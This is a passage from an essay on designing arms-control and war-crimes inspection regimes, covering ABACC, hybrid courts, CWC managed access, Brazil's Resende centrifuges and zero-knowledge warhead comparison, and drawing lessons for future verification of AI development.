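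A secretariat also has less reason than a rival to pursue a suspicion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection takes place only if a member state requests one, and none did in the Convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right when a great power backs the suspected violator. They propose that anomalies in computing activity trigger AI inspections automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Until such triggers exist, an army with a violation to hide may well prefer a secretariat to a rival's inspectors, and the rival's hawks may distrust the secretariat for the same reason.

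Recruitment would be harder for AI than it has been for chemical weapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, so it loses experienced staff. An AI inspectorate on similar terms might have to hire people who hope to join the companies they inspect. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI laboratory, could have the same conflict of interest.

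### Neighbours who check each other

Brazil and Argentina were rivals, and each worried about the other's uranium enrichment programme, as did much of the world. In response, they set up a joint agency, the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which verifies that neither country diverts nuclear material to weapons.

Argentina and Brazil each nominate inspectors, and a joint commission with two members from each country appoints them. A secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians calls them in for particular missions, and its two top officials, one from each country, swap posts every year. Each inspector checks plants in the other country. Most of the time the inspectors do other work in their own country's nuclear industry, which makes them more effective, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). It probably also makes them more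 considerate, because an Argentine engineer who oversteps at a Brazilian plant can expect similar treatment when Brazilians inspect his own.

ABACC's inspectors come from the neighbouring country, as they did at Votkinsk, but the host has an equal share in the office that receives their findings. A nuclear establishment that cares about its autonomy can accept this much more easily than a verdict from the IAEA or the United States. The checking is also substantial. In 2024 ABACC carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, and made 61 further visits to check the design of facilities. The two countries have equal rights, but Brazil hosted 387 of the 543 inspector-days, about 71 per cent, largely because a Brazilian power station was moving spent fuel into dry storage.

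Other countries may worry that Argentina and Brazil would overlook each other's weapons work if both wanted a bomb, and nothing in ABACC's own structure rules this out. The two states addressed this by signing an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, in force since 1994, that added international safeguards to the bilateral ones. The two agencies now inspect jointly, and ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries.

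It is harder to judge how much ABACC helped end the rivalry and how much the rivalry's end made ABACC possible. Both countries had returned to civilian rule by 1985. NTI lists a Brazilian delegation's visit to Argentina's Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant in 1987 and an Argentine visit to Brazil's Aramar plant in 1988, three years before the treaty. In the Institute for Science and International Security's *Afternoon Session*, a participant recalls that the original plan was for each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other's facilities, without a joint agency. Ad hoc inspections began in early 1991, some months before the two governments signed the treaty. Rivals that won't let each other's engineers visit informally probably can't start with a joint agency.

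### Mixed national and foreign staff

A hybrid court, which combines national and international judges, staff or law, can address questions that an exchange of engineers cannot, such as whether soldiers committed murder. Van Schaack (2016), in *The Building Blocks of Hybrid Justice*, explains that these courts usually sit in the country concerned, cost less to set up than a new international institution, and let national lawyers work alongside foreign ones. She also warns that local staff may be open to political manipulation. It therefore matters whether national or international members hold the majority.

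The UN Secretary-General appointed most of the judges on the Special Court for Sierra Leone, two of the three at trial and three of the five on appeal. The government appointed the rest. It had asked for the court, but appointing a minority of the judges did not protect its own side. In 2003 the court's American prosecutor, also appointed by the Secretary-General, indicted Sam Hinga Norman, the serving interior minister, who had led a pro-government militia during the civil war.

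Cambodia's government would not accept those terms for trying the surviving leaders of the Khmer Rouge, which ruled the country from 1975 to 1979. UN experts had first proposed a court with only foreign judges, but Prime Minister Hun Sen wanted a Cambodian court with foreigners assisting. The compromise gave Cambodians most of the seats in every chamber but required a supermajority for decisions.

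The Trial Chamber had three Cambodian and two foreign judges, and a decision needed four votes. The Supreme Court Chamber, which heard appeals, had four Cambodian and three foreign judges and needed five votes. In both chambers, the Cambodian judges needed the vote of at least one foreign judge to reach a decision, and the foreign judges needed the votes of at least two Cambodians. Either group could therefore block a decision by voting together, and in the Trial Chamber any two judges could do so.

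A rule like this can easily produce deadlock, so what happens after a deadlock matters as much as the number of votes required. At trial, a chamber without four votes could not convict. But during investigations, the founding agreement required a case to go forward if the Cambodian and foreign prosecutors (or investigating judges) disagreed about pursuing a suspect and the five-judge Pre-Trial Chamber could not find four votes to settle the dispute.

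This should have stopped the government from protecting anyone at that stage, but it failed in the case of Meas Muth, who had commanded the Khmer Rouge navy. Hun Sen had said publicly that he would allow no further trials. The Cambodian investigating judge dismissed the case, the foreign one indicted Meas Muth, and the Pre-Trial Chamber split. The court closed the case in 2021 without a trial. Foreign judges with a veto can prevent a government from using a court as it likes, but they can't make its officials carry a case forward.

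Advocates of local judges argue mainly that people are readier to accept a court whose judges resemble their society. They also argue that judges who know the country understand its witnesses better. They add that a local judge need not act on behalf of any group, and that merit should still come first. For the foreign judges, they prefer people who come from uninvolved neighbouring states, share the country's legal tradition, or speak a local language. Sierra Leone's court partly did this by taking nominations from West African and Commonwealth states.

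Surveys offer some support for using local judges. In 2010 the Human Rights Center at Berkeley found that 83 per cent of Cambodians thought the court should be involved in responding to Khmer Rouge crimes. In a 2008 survey about the Yugoslavia tribunal, which had no judges from the region, only 19 per cent of people in Serbia and 25 per cent in Croatia thought the tribunal served the region's interests. But the figure in Kosovo, which also had no judge on the tribunal, was 68 per cent. Kosovo Albanians had been victims of Serbian forces, so support seems to have depended more on whom the tribunal prosecuted than on who its judges were.

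There are other reasons to doubt a simple rule. Most of the Khmer Rouge's victims belonged to the same ethnic group as their killers, whereas in a country divided by ethnicity, a local judge belongs to one side. Mixing local and foreign judges can also go badly. At one point most of Sierra Leone's judiciary reportedly refused to work with the special court because they found their foreign colleagues patronising. Public acceptance is also separate from the army's. A general who fears prosecution may favour local judges because he thinks he can influence them, and his victims might prefer foreign judges for the same reason.

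### Outsiders whom both sides trust

In Northern Ireland in the 1990s, a joint team from the two sides could not have inspected the weapons of the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The IRA would not hand its arms to the British state because that would look like surrender, and unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom, would not take the IRA's word that it had disarmed. In 1997 the British and Irish governments set up an international commission to oversee disarmament by all the paramilitary groups. John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, chaired the commission, which reported to both governments. Its other members were Finnish and American.

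Two other outsiders did a more limited job first. In 2000 the IRA agreed to let Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had negotiated the end of apartheid for the African National Congress, inspect some of its arms dumps. They made three rounds of visits in about a year and reported that the weapons were secure and that nobody could use them without the inspectors finding out. The dumps stayed in place and their locations remained secret. This let the IRA show restraint before it agreed to disarm.

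Secrecy also dealt with the fear of prosecution. British and Irish laws gave an amnesty for offences committed while handing over weapons, and barred those weapons as evidence in criminal trials. Someone who led the commission to a rifle therefore didn't have to worry that a laboratory would link it to a killing.

The harm done by this secrecy became obvious in October 2003. De Chastelain had watched the IRA destroy a large quantity of arms, but the IRA would not let him describe what he had seen. David Trimble, the leading unionist, decided that this was not enough for his voters and halted a planned political deal. The next year another unionist leader, Ian Paisley, demanded photographs, which the IRA refused as a humiliation. In September 2005 the commission reported that the IRA had put all its arms out of use, in quantities consistent with the security forces' estimates. A Catholic priest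 and a Methodist minister had also watched, and they publicly vouched for the result. Adding witnesses whom each community knew did not weaken the IRA's security, and it could have been done earlier.

The IRA was an armed group, not a state, so this example needs care when applied to states. The IRA had no lawful claim to its weapons and could not invoke sovereignty, and the two governments could change the criminal law to suit the inspection. Foreigners who want to inspect an army usually have no such power over it. The British army's own commitments came under outside review only later. The Independent Monitoring Commission, which began work in 2004, reported on the army's withdrawal of troops and watchtowers as well as on paramilitary violence.

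### A national court under outside review

Colombia went furthest in limiting the role of foreigners. Its government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla movement, agreed in 2016 to set up a Special Jurisdiction for Peace to try serious crimes by both guerrillas and soldiers. The first version of the agreement included a minority of foreign judges. After voters narrowly rejected the agreement in a referendum, the revised text required all the judges to be Colombian and limited foreign jurists to giving opinions. However, three of the five people who selected the judges came from abroad.

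Defendants who tell the full truth and accept responsibility have their liberty restricted for five to eight years but do not go to ordinary prison. Those who deny their guilt and are convicted can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison. An officer therefore has much less to lose by cooperating than he would before an ordinary criminal court, though he still loses his reputation.

The outside check comes from the International Criminal Court, which under complementarity could take up cases itself if Colombia's own trials were not genuine. Its prosecutor had kept the country under examination since 2004. In October 2021 Karim Khan, then the prosecutor, closed that examination and signed an agreement in which the government promised to fund the Special Jurisdiction, protect its staff and respect its independence. The prosecutor kept the right to reconsider the closure if circumstances changed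 significantly, for example if the state obstructed the trials.

Under this agreement, the prosecutor in The Hague relies on information from the government, the Special Jurisdiction and outside groups, and nobody from his office inspects barracks. His only sanction is to reopen the file, and that threat may have weakened once he closed it, since reopening it would mean admitting a mistake. Even so, the Special Jurisdiction has pursued much more senior people than Colombia's earlier trials, which concentrated on low-ranking defendants. It found in 2021 that soldiers had killed at least 6,402 civilians between 2002 and 2008 and presented them as combat deaths, and in 2023 it charged Mario Montoya, a former commander of the army. It is unclear how much of this is due to outside pressure, because Colombian judges, victims' groups and journalists were pushing in the same direction.

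### What the Uppsala studies add

Individual cases like these can't show which kind of inspector states usually choose. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University maintains a database of arms control agreements, and three teams used it in April 2026 to look for patterns. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms from 31 agreements by who inspects and by whether the agreement has two parties or more than two.

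In agreements between two parties, the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms (95 per cent). In agreements with more members, they do so in 53 per cent. A body created by the treaty carries out the checks in another 26 per cent, and an existing outside body in 21 per cent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who use the same 99 mechanisms but count 33 treaties, offer a plausible explanation. Mutual visits are harder to arrange among hundreds of states than between two, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. The same paper also reports that international bodies use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspect each other.

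International bodies account for 21 per cent of all mechanisms but 9 of the 13 challenge verifications. Chennery and colleagues infer that institutional credibility matters when relations are adversarial. That may be right, but the numbers are small, and the mechanisms aren't independent observations because several can come from one treaty. The database also records what treaties provide for, which can be very different from what inspectors do. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, but they have not been used.

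In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues asked whether more dangerous weapons get stricter verification. They gave each of 31 agreements a score from 0 to 100 based on six features: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the inspectors' independence, whether inspections start automatically, provisions on satellites and other national means, and how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8, the INF Treaty at 53.7 and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran at 48.8. They conclude that politics explains the exceptions better than danger does, and that multilateral settings produce weaker verification even for equally dangerous weapons.

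These scores are weak evidence about which inspectors work best. The team chose the weights itself and counted the inspectors' independence for less than the number of mechanisms, which favours long American–Soviet treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system but scores 18.8, slightly more than the Antarctic Treaty, whose leading members may send observers to any station at any time. The Iran deal also fits poorly with the claim about multilateral settings, because it had several parties and relied on the IAEA.

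All three analyses came from a two-day online research sprint, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data*, so they are best read as first looks at the data. Their advice on AI differs. Chennery and colleagues would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will be insufficient and want a purpose-built organisation. The data can't show which approach is better, because states choose their inspectors to suit the politics of the moment and nobody can observe how the same agreement would have fared with different inspectors.

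### Matching inspectors to objections

A designer who knows why an institution objects can at least avoid sending the inspectors it has most reason to fear. If the generals worry about targeting, a rival's officers are the worst choice. If they worry about trials, a rival's officers may be the least threatening choice and a foreign prosecutor the most. States can also combine arrangements, as Brazil and Argentina did by adding the IAEA. No choice of inspector will satisfy an institution that is hiding a violation, so the last column shows how it could best hope to escape detection or judgement under each arrangement.

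| Who checks | Who appoints them | Who receives their findings | Motive it eases | Motive it leaves | What a violator would hope for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary's inspectors (INF) | The rival government, though the host can reject individuals | The rival government, with a copy for the host | Fear of prosecution | Fear of spying | Disputes over procedure at the gate |
| An international secretariat (IAEA, OPCW) | The head of the organisation | A board of member states | Fear of spying, in part | Loss of autonomy | Members unwilling to accuse |
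| Neighbours with a joint agency (ABACC) | A joint commission | A joint secretariat | Loss of autonomy | Fear of spying, if relations sour | Collusion between the two states |
| A mixed court (Sierra Leone, Cambodia) | The government and the UN | The public, through judgments | Loss of autonomy, in part | Fear of prosecution | National officials who stall |
| Trusted third parties (Northern Ireland) | Governments, with the armed group's acquiescence | Both governments, in limited detail | Fear of prosecution and of spying | Loss of autonomy, in part | Secrecy that hides an incomplete handover |
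| A national court under outside review (Colombia) | A selection panel with foreign members | The public, with the ICC prosecutor watching | Loss of autonomy | Fear of prosecution, especially among commanders | A reviewer reluctant to reopen the file |

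## Limiting what inspectors can see and report

A Merovian general who has agreed to admit inspectors from a neutral secretariat will still want to keep them away from the radar in the next building. He can ask for limits on where they go, what their instruments record, or what they write down and who reads it. Any limit could also hide a violation, so the other side will want something in return for accepting it.

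### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The rules for challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention set out this exchange in detail. Article IX, published as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member demand such an inspection at any place under another member's control. The OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. A suspected state therefore needs broad support on the Council to block an inspection, whereas in the UN Security Council one permanent member's veto would be enough.

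The requesting state has to name the site and disclose the information behind its suspicion. None of the inspectors may be a citizen of either state. The detailed procedure is in an annex, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which sets these deadlines for a site that the host has not declared:

| Hours after the team reaches the country | What the host must have done by then |
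|---|---|
| 12 before arrival | Received the request and the location of the site |
| 12 | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 | Given them access inside |

A host can thus wait up to five days after learning of the inspection before letting the inspectors in. They then have 84 hours inside unless the host agrees to more.

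The requesting state draws the first perimeter, at least ten metres outside any building. The host may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose all of the first. The host can therefore keep inspectors further back for a while, but it can't exclude a building. If they still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter becomes final. Meanwhile, the inspectors log departing vehicles, which they may examine within negotiated limits, and take air, soil and waste-water samples just outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars on the way out, so anything small enough to carry could leave unchecked.

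Inside the perimeter, the inspectors have managed access. The host's staff first brief the team and point out what they consider sensitive. The inspectors then draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate limits on the spot for each place and activity. The host can clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's lists. In exceptional cases, it can admit only individual inspectors rather than the whole team.

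It can also ask for random selective access, in which inspectors choose which buildings to enter, up to an agreed share. If a base has 40 buildings and inspectors may enter 10, the host keeps 30 private but doesn't know in advance which ones. As with the missile canisters at Votkinsk, a random choice is more likely to expose illegal work spread over several buildings than a single hidden laboratory.

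When the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden object is unrelated to the suspicion. Suppose Tarsia suspects that Merovia is making nerve agent in a hall where the army also repairs a secret radar. The colonel in charge can cover the radar, but he must then offer inspectors another way to check. He might lift a corner of the cover, let an inspector look in from the doorway, or allow a floor swab that a machine tests only for listed chemicals. The swab is probably the best offer, because it would detect nerve agent and reveals nothing about the radar. A look from the doorway mostly shows the covered object's size.

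Nobody can force the colonel to make a good offer, but the inspectors can describe his conduct in their report, which must assess the access and cooperation they received as well as give their findings. The host sees a draft and may ask for the removal of confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons, but the OPCW's secretariat decides whether to remove it. All member states receive the final report, while the secretariat keeps the detailed evidence.

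### Why nobody has asked for a challenge inspection

According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025. In April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

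States have preferred milder steps, such as asking the OPCW for ad hoc missions, for example in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In March 2026 France took part in a joint request for clarification, which the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) mentions. Under Article IX, a state that receives such a request through the Executive Council has ten days to answer but doesn't have to let anyone in.

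States probably avoid requesting inspections because a request is too risky for the accuser. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, who found that states hesitate to expose a violation when doing so would reveal how they detected it. The accuser also risks a complaint that it has abused its right to request an inspection. And if the suspected state uses its five days to clean the building, the inspectors' report will help that state. Another possible explanation is that the threat of inspection has been enough to deter violations, but the attacks in Syria after it joined the Convention in 2013 make that hard to believe.

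Many members have not made the practical arrangements for inspections either. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies a team could use. Anyone who copies the challenge procedure is therefore adopting a carefully negotiated text that no government has tried against an unwilling host.

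### Brazil's centrifuges

In 2004, inspectors and Brazil disagreed over the use of physical screens at a Brazilian nuclear plant. The plant used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to increase the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Brazil's power reactors needed uranium with about 3.5 per cent uranium-235, and a bomb typically needs 90 per cent or more, but the same machines can produce both.

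Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. The navy had developed the centrifuges and, according to Kassenova's *Brazil's Nuclear Kaleidoscope*, leased the technology to the state company running the plant. The Arms Control Association reported that when IAEA inspectors arrived in April 2004, they could monitor uranium entering and leaving, but Brazil barred them from seeing many of the centrifuge components. Celso Amorim, the foreign minister, said in EBC's *Amorim* (2004) that Brazil did not want to reveal its technological advances. Its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings instead of one, which Brazil considered a commercial advantage. According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, officials reportedly also feared that two hours would be too short to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors came in.

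Brazil argued that inspectors who measured everything going in and coming out had all they needed. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, explained why this might not be enough. Behind a screen, the operator could connect the centrifuges to a second, undeclared supply of uranium. Suppose, with invented figures, that the machines can process 100 tonnes a year and the operator declares 60. Inspectors weigh 60 tonnes going in and 60 coming out, so the accounts balance, while another 40 tonnes pass through unrecorded. The inspectors would think the plant was less efficient than it was. To detect the discrepancy, they would need to know the centrifuges' capacity, and Brazil's secrecy about the design left outsiders guessing at it.

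The article also cast doubt on Brazil's stated motive, since the IAEA had a long record of protecting commercial secrets. It suggested that Brazil was hiding where the design came from. A former employee of a German centrifuge firm, whom Brazil had arrested in 1996, had allegedly helped the programme, and inspectors might recognise European technology. Brazil insisted that the technology was entirely its own. If the article was right, the screen hid the design's embarrassing origin rather than a bomb programme. The article found little evidence that Brazil wanted a bomb.

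The two sides settled the dispute by treating the pipes and the centrifuges separately. On 19 October Brazil let inspectors see pipes and valves while panels still hid other components, and the inspectors returned in November to confirm information about the plant. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) reports that on 25 November Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, announced an agreement in principle that he was confident would allow credible inspections and protect Brazil's commercial secrets. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the plant's first module but had to redesign the casings for later ones. The plan also included extra containment and surveillance where uranium gas enters and leaves the groups of linked centrifuges.

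This bargain was sensible because inspectors can trace pipes without seeing bearings. New casings could presumably also hide the bearings permanently, so nobody would need to rush to put up covers before a visit. In an American embassy cable from that November, reproduced in Scoop's *Cablegate*, a Brazilian diplomat calls the talks routine and says the officials involved knew how to reach agreement despite the political attention. Inspectors from ABACC, the Brazilian–Argentine agency, and the IAEA have since trained together at the plant.

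### Information barriers

At Resende, most of the evidence was in a different part of the machine from the secret, but with a nuclear warhead the evidence is itself secret. A detector that can identify weapons-grade plutonium by the characteristic energies of its gamma rays also collects data about the weapon's design. An information barrier gives inspectors a yes-or-no answer and withholds the underlying data. Typically, the detector sends its measurements to a small computer in a sealed box, which compares them with a threshold both sides have agreed on, lights a green or red lamp, and saves nothing.

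Britain and Norway began working together on verifying warhead dismantlement in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help it acquire them, so the two had to keep design secrets from passing between them even though they were allies. They swapped roles for an exercise in Norway in 2009. Norwegians played officials of Torland, a nuclear-armed country dismantling a weapon, and Britons played inspectors from Luvania, which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source replaced the plutonium. British specialists, who normally protect such secrets, had to work with an inspector's restricted access. Norwegians played the inspectors in another exercise in Britain in 2010.

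The exercises suggested that foreign inspectors could follow a mock weapon through dismantlement without learning its secrets. It was harder to establish trust in the measuring equipment, as the United States, Russia and the IAEA had found a decade earlier. The host worries that the equipment contains a hidden memory or transmitter, while the inspectors worry about a hidden switch that turns its lamp green whatever it measures. Once the equipment has measured a real weapon, the host won't let the inspectors open it to check.

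One remedy is to make ten identical boxes and let the inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host had rigged one box, there would be a one-in-ten chance that the inspectors used it for the measurement. If it had rigged more than one, at least one would be among the nine taken apart, though the inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering.

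Even an accurate green lamp may show only that a container holds more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A host could pass that test with a lump of plutonium and keep the warhead.

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

Inspectors can avoid that weakness by comparing two warheads. If they have one they believe is genuine, perhaps because they chose it at random from missiles on active duty, they can test whether a second is identical to it. In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to do this without revealing the design of either warhead. They took the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

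In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to an array of detectors. Some parts of the warhead stop more neutrons than others, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the negative of that picture. To use invented figures again, if 380 neutrons would pass through the genuine warhead to one detector, the host preloads that detector with 620 counts, for a total of 1,000. Where 700 would get through, it preloads 300. If the second warhead is identical, every detector ends up at about 1,000 and the inspectors see a blank picture. If it is a dummy that lets 500 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector shows 1,120.

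Real counts fluctuate by chance, and the size of the fluctuation could reveal the hidden number, so the preloaded counts must fluctuate in the same way. The total then typically varies by about 32 either way, as any count averaging 1,000 would, whatever the warhead contributed.

A dishonest host could load the negative of the dummy instead. The inspectors guard against this by having the host prepare two sets of detectors and then tossing a coin to decide which set goes behind the genuine warhead and which behind the other. A host that has prepared one set to suit the dummy succeeds only if the toss puts that set behind the dummy. Over ten rounds with fresh detectors, its chance of succeeding every time is 1 in 1,024.

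Glaser, Goldston and two colleagues published a laboratory test in 2016 that used steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead. Their detectors contained a gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles, so they had no electronics that anyone could rig. The test could confirm that two arrangements of cubes matched without revealing the arrangement, and it could detect when they differed. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported success with a related method that uses high-energy X-rays and is sensitive to particular isotopes, also without testing a real warhead.

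The secrecy also holds only when the inspected warhead matches the reference warhead. If an honest host places a warhead slightly crooked, the detectors record the difference, which may reveal part of the design. And if the reference warhead is a dummy, a perfect match means that the inspected one is a dummy too. Researchers have proposed cryptographic proofs based on the same principle to verify claims about AI training.

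### When better sensors make agreement harder

The bubble detectors were simple enough for both sides to understand, an advantage a more sophisticated sensor may lack. Vaynman, who developed the model of the transparency–security trade-off with Coe, argues that better monitoring technology can make arms control less likely because it also makes spying more effective. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both governments quietly accepted.

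She is most optimistic about technology that works from outside a country's borders. A state reveals nothing more by signing an agreement that relies on satellites, because they would photograph its bases anyway. Small, cheap satellites therefore widen the range of things states could agree to limit. They also make some inspections less damaging to the host, because an army loses little by listing a base as an inspection site if anyone can buy a picture of it.

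Equipment that needs the host's permission helps only if the host can limit what it collects and confirm that the limit works. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. A human inspector gives the host little of it. The host can decide where he walks and confiscate his notes, but it can't control where he looks or find out what he remembers. A fixed camera with a narrow view and a set resolution gives the host more control. A secret, highly advanced sensor may be worse than either, because its owner would have to reveal how it works to reassure the host. Vaynman notes that well-known or even outdated technology can help both sides understand the risks.

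New technology can also help states hide things. Agreement becomes harder if they can hide violations and easier if they can hide secrets unrelated to the agreement, and Vaynman expects most innovations to help with both. On balance, she concludes that small satellites should make agreements more likely and that AI used for monitoring should make them less likely, because host states can't be sure what an algorithm will extract from the data. She expects drones to make agreements more likely if they stay outside the host state's territory, but less likely if the agreement requires letting them in.

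These forecasts concerned tools that, apart from satellites, inspectors were not yet using under treaties. AI has advanced a great deal since, which probably strengthens her worry. A general who lets inspectors keep a blurred photograph today has to consider what a future system could recover from it. The neutron comparison largely avoids this risk because inspectors never possess the secret picture.

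### What the Red Cross keeps to itself

A host that can't control what inspectors see may still be able to control who they report to. When the International Committee of the Red Cross visits prisoners in wars and other conflicts, its delegates ask to see all the prisoners and all parts of the prison, to talk to prisoners without guards present, and to return as often as they wish. In exchange, they normally report only to the authorities responsible for the prison. UN prison inspectors also work largely in confidence.

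The Red Cross's promise of confidentiality extends to court proceedings. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled that a former Red Cross employee could not testify about what he had learned in his work, and the International Criminal Court's rules similarly protect the organisation's information. An officer who fears prosecution therefore risks much less from a Red Cross visit than from an investigator's.

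Abu Ghraib, a prison that American forces ran in Iraq after the invasion, showed the drawback of gaining access through confidentiality. Red Cross delegates saw prisoners being abused there in October 2003 and complained privately to the American authorities. The public learned of the abuse the following April, when an American television programme broadcast photographs, and the Red Cross's own report came out in May only because someone leaked it. Confidentiality had let the delegates into the prison and given commanders an early warning, but for months it also kept journalists and voters from asking why the commanders had not acted on that warning.

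The Red Cross may break its usual silence about serious and repeated violations when private appeals have failed, as it did over Myanmar in 2007. It also reserves the right to publish a whole report if a government publishes a flattering extract. This second rule would be worth copying in any confidential inspection, because it stops a host from using the inspectors' silence as an endorsement.

But a treaty partner needs more than the Red Cross normally provides. A confidential report to Merovia's general staff can help improve the staff's behaviour, but Tarsia learns nothing from it and so cannot judge whether Merovia is keeping its promise. The Chemical Weapons Convention's division between a report for all members and evidence that stays with the secretariat is a better model for verification.

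### Protection that convinces nobody

Hosts can win so many protections that passing an inspection is almost no evidence of compliance. Suppose a Tarsian analyst thinks there is an even chance that Merovia is complying. If an honest host always passes the inspection and a cheating one passes 95 times in 100, a pass should raise her confidence only from 50 to 51 per cent. If a cheating host would pass 20 times in 100, it should raise her confidence to 83 per cent. She can't make this calculation if the limits on the inspectors are secret, so the host should at least let the inspectors disclose what they were not allowed to see.

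Protection that was tolerable at one site may also be too broad at another. Before the dispute at Resende, the IAEA had for several years let Brazil's navy screen centrifuges from view at a small pilot plant. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* expected Brazil to cite this as a precedent, but argued that the pilot plant had handled so little uranium that any unexplained loss was small, whereas Resende would eventually be able to enrich enough for dozens of bombs a year.

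Outsiders could judge the settlement only from ElBaradei's assurance and press reports. Squassoni and Fite saw no reason to question Brazil's basic commitment to remaining without nuclear weapons, but they relied on its political record and the end of its military rivalry with Argentina, not on inspections at Resende. Iran, which was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, had no such record. The article in *Science* warned that Iran could demand whatever Brazil obtained, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave no legal ground for treating the two differently. In a country they distrusted, inspectors could still gather useful evidence if only the bearings were covered and the pipes stayed in view, but not if a screen surrounded all the centrifuges.

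## Winning ratification, legal authority and public support

Limits on what inspectors see may satisfy the engineers at a centrifuge plant, but a legislature still has to approve the agreement. Legislators want strict checks on the other side and tolerable checks on their own. These demands conflict when inspection is reciprocal, because each country has to accept the same inspections it demands of the other.

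### Three inspections or seven

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy proposing an end to nuclear tests and accepting inspections on Soviet soil in principle. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed this but corrected him about how many inspections the United States had suggested. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet deputy minister that two to four a year might be enough. Dean insisted that he had mentioned only eight to ten, which was already a reduction from the earlier range of 12 to 20. Khrushchev was offering two or three, and had probably thought this met the American figure. He replied in January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and was consenting only for the sake of an agreement.

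The inspections concerned underground tests. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but an underground explosion may be detectable at a distance only by the tremor it causes, which resembles a small earthquake. Seismologists could often tell the two apart. A tremor that began tens of kilometres down had to be an earthquake, because nobody could have drilled that deep to plant a bomb. An explosion also pushes the ground outwards in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others. Background noise hid these differences when the signal was weak, so some events remained unexplained each year. To settle such a case, inspectors would have had to search the area for signs of drilling and perhaps drill for radioactive debris.

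Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 events a year on Soviet territory remain unexplained and that inspectors choose among them at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 36% |
| 7 | 23% | 68% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% |

Real inspectors would do better than random selection by choosing the most suspicious events. Better seismology could also reduce the number of inspections needed. If it cut the unexplained events from 30 to 12, three random inspections would have a 25 per cent chance of catching a single test, slightly higher than the chance with seven inspections among 30 events.

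This is why the two leaders argued about where to put unmanned seismic stations. Khrushchev had proposed three locations, all outside the areas with the most earthquakes. Kennedy answered that stations there would help detect events but would do little to identify them as earthquakes. He wanted stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent, where earthquakes were common, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of the three stations.

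Khrushchev also worried that inspectors would spy while travelling to a site. Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precaution during the journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. They disagreed more seriously over Khrushchev's wish to confine inspections to earthquake zones, since an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be especially suspicious. Kennedy conceded that such a tremor might come from near a secret defence installation, but he could only hope that the two sides would find a solution.

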